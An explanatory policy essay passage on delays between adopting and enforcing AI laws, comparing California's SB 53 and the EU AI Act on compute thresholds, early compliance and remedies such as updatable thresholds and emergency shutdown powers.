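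Other laws already cover some of the same conduct. Before the AI Act's bans applied, European data protection authorities had acted against some of the banned practices, and discrimination law still applies to employers who discriminate through software. Older laws leave a wider gap in the safety of frontier models, because few of them let an authority demand test results before anyone gets hurt.

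A delay in enforcement does much less harm if the authority can later examine what happened during it. The EU's AI Office has asked about incidents from before its powers began, whereas Colorado's attorney general may never investigate breaches committed during the court-ordered stay.

Products that are permanently exempt from the rules are a more lasting problem than unfair treatment during the delay. This harm is also easier to attribute to the delay, because the EU's postponement gave makers of high-risk systems 16 more months to qualify for the legacy rule.

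A fixed end date would limit the damage. The EU set one for older AI image generators and for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, so its legislators could have set one for systems used by private employers and banks too. The main objection is cost, because a maker might have to redesign or withdraw a product that customers bought in good faith. Several years' notice would answer most of that objection.

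Rules can also be out of date by the time they apply. The AI Act's 2024 list of bans did not mention apps that make fake nude images of real people. The EU added these apps to the list in 2026 because they had spread since the Act was adopted, and the new ban applied 873 days after the original list was published. Only 131 of those days came after the new ban was published, so most of the gap was the time it took to change the law, and a shorter transition period would not have closed it.

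### When a computing threshold falls behind

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 2025), Orrick expected more models to cross this threshold as computing advanced and investment continued. Lawyers therefore worried that the law would gradually cover too many developers.

The opposite seems to have happened at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and so is in a position to know the figure.

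These models remain outside SB 53 even though it counts the computation used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has clarified that its own figure includes such later training.

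The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so better training methods can leave a capable model outside it. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and new methods then cut the computation needed for the same ability by two thirds. The next equally capable model would take 10^26 operations, and the law would not cover it. A commenter on backslashN's post used similar figures for Claude Fable 5, but they are guesses.

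Anthropic is probably still covered. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun training, one model above the threshold. The same commenter thought the Mythos and Fable models were probably above it and several of the Opus models below. Anthropic would then still need a safety framework and whistleblower protections. But the duties to publish a report with each release and to report critical incidents concern frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release an Opus model below the threshold without a release report. A company that never crosses the threshold has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models become.

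*California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. SB 53 had one of the shortest lags of any AI law, but its threshold still became a poor guide to models' abilities within about a year, so starting a rule quickly does not keep its content current.

The EU's threshold is more flexible:

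| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Computation counted | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | All work meant to improve the model before release, including making artificial training data |
| Effect of crossing it | The law covers the model | The law presumes systemic risk, which the provider can dispute |
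| Less computation but high ability | Not covered | The Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk |
| Who can change the threshold | The legislature | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Developers often train a small model on synthetic data, such as the answers of a larger model. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to produce this data toward its threshold, while SB 53 does not mention it.

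Even so, the EU's lower threshold only delays the point at which capable models fall below it. If better methods twice more cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the threshold. The low threshold may also cover older or weaker models that no longer pose unusual risks. The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect changes such as more efficient algorithms. This is far quicker than amending the Act, since the Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object.

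Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.14* (2025), the Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the new threshold would normally apply from 1 January 2028, 824 days after Newsom signed SB 53. An urgent bill passed by a two-thirds majority could take effect at once.

### Companies that act before they have to

A postponed or unenforced rule can still change what companies do. Most leading AI developers signed the EU's code of practice a year before the Commission could fine them, and some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the city's law. If most companies prepare early, the public goes without protection for less time than the legal delay lasts.

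The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks that some developers published before SB 53. These frameworks show that voluntary action is possible. They are weaker evidence that companies acted because of the law, since several had already promised governments at an international summit in 2024 to publish such documents.

Better measurements exist for the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which had the same 751-day lag as most of the original AI Act. Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, repeatedly checked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,579 sites in total. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the day the GDPR began to apply. After that day, 62.1% of sites showed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points from January 2018.

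So the approaching date changed behaviour on a large scale, but much of the visible work came at the end of the two years. A longer wait would probably have delayed much of that work too. The study measured what visitors could see, such as policies and notices, so it could not show whether the companies handled personal data better internally.

Some companies comply early, so not every day of delay is a day without protection. But early compliance is likely to be most common for documents and notices, which are cheap to produce and public, and among companies that care about their reputation. It is a poor substitute for a duty to test hiring software, because the results can expose an employer to a lawsuit.

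### What could shorten the wait

**Commissioning standards before a law is adopted** would shorten the wait for technical detail. The European Commission tried this with the AI Act, but the experts drafting the standards had to work from an unfinished text, and the first standard still came too late. Starting early is more likely to work for settled topics, such as what a system must log, than for requirements legislators are still disputing. For narrow technical tasks, a government can also publish the rule and its standard together, as China did for labelling.

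**Fallback rules** would stop a late agency or standards body from holding up a duty. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which was vetoed, had a simple one. If a state agency had not set new computing thresholds by 1 January 2027, the definition in the bill would have stayed in force until it did. The AI Act also has a fallback, the Commission's power to write common specifications, but the Commission has not used it for the high-risk rules. A computing threshold is easier to write into a law in advance than a method for testing accuracy, which takes experts and time to develop. Standards bodies may also work less urgently if a usable substitute exists.

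**Thresholds that an agency can update** would keep a rule's content current. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a legal definition that changes with the technology, because an overly broad one burdens fairly harmless models. California's legislators removed the power to update thresholds from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

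Companies reasonably object that a developer planning a training run months ahead needs to know which rules will apply. An agency may also be slow. California's privacy agency took 304 days for the formal part of its rulemaking alone. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if every state updates its own threshold, developers will face a growing number of different definitions. It notes that a Michigan bill would ignore computation and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation would rather have states follow common national and international standards.

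A better measure than computation is hard to find. The California Department of Technology has to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Computation does well on the first two. Test results track ability more closely, but they aren't available until the model exists. Spending is easier to audit, but a spending threshold would also go out of date as hardware got cheaper and methods improved. The EU combines a computing threshold with the power to classify individual models, which seems the best available compromise, provided the AI Office has enough staff to use it.

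**Duties tied to the state of the art** become stricter as technology improves, without new legislation. According to the preamble of the EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent, a general image generator's safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably work. A provider must therefore improve its filters as better ones appear. However, nobody can be sure in advance what a court will consider state of the art, and small companies are least able to bear that risk. Without the requirement that safeguards demonstrably work, the industry could set a low standard by doing little.

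**Slowing the technology** would give the law more time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each developer adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. In response, Kaplan supported work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One weakness is that loss leaves out the abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. The limits would also be voluntary, and outsiders would have to trust the developers' own measurements.

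**Emergency powers** would let an authority act before the ordinary rules take effect. In November 2026, the Governor of California published a proposal to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit AI systems that design their own successors. The agency behind it had consulted the emergency services office and four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. Agencies also have orders to implement two new laws on independent auditors faster.

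Officials could misuse a shutdown power or act on poor evidence, so a court should be able to review an order quickly. The power would also do little about a model that people have already downloaded, or an incident that the state never hears about. Wider incident reporting, which the proposal includes, would therefore have to come first or at the same time. Another recommendation, that the state set baseline safety standards in place of the companies' own, could lengthen the wait because somebody would have to write them, a step SB 53 avoided.

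*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues against giving up on legislation, even though some people expect AI to be able to train more powerful successors by itself as soon as the summer of 2027. A law adopted in early December 2026 would apply in March 2027 if it had SB 53's 94-day lag, but not until late December 2028 if it took the 751 days that the EU's rules for general-purpose models took to become enforceable. California's proposals still need legislation, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until 1 January 2028.
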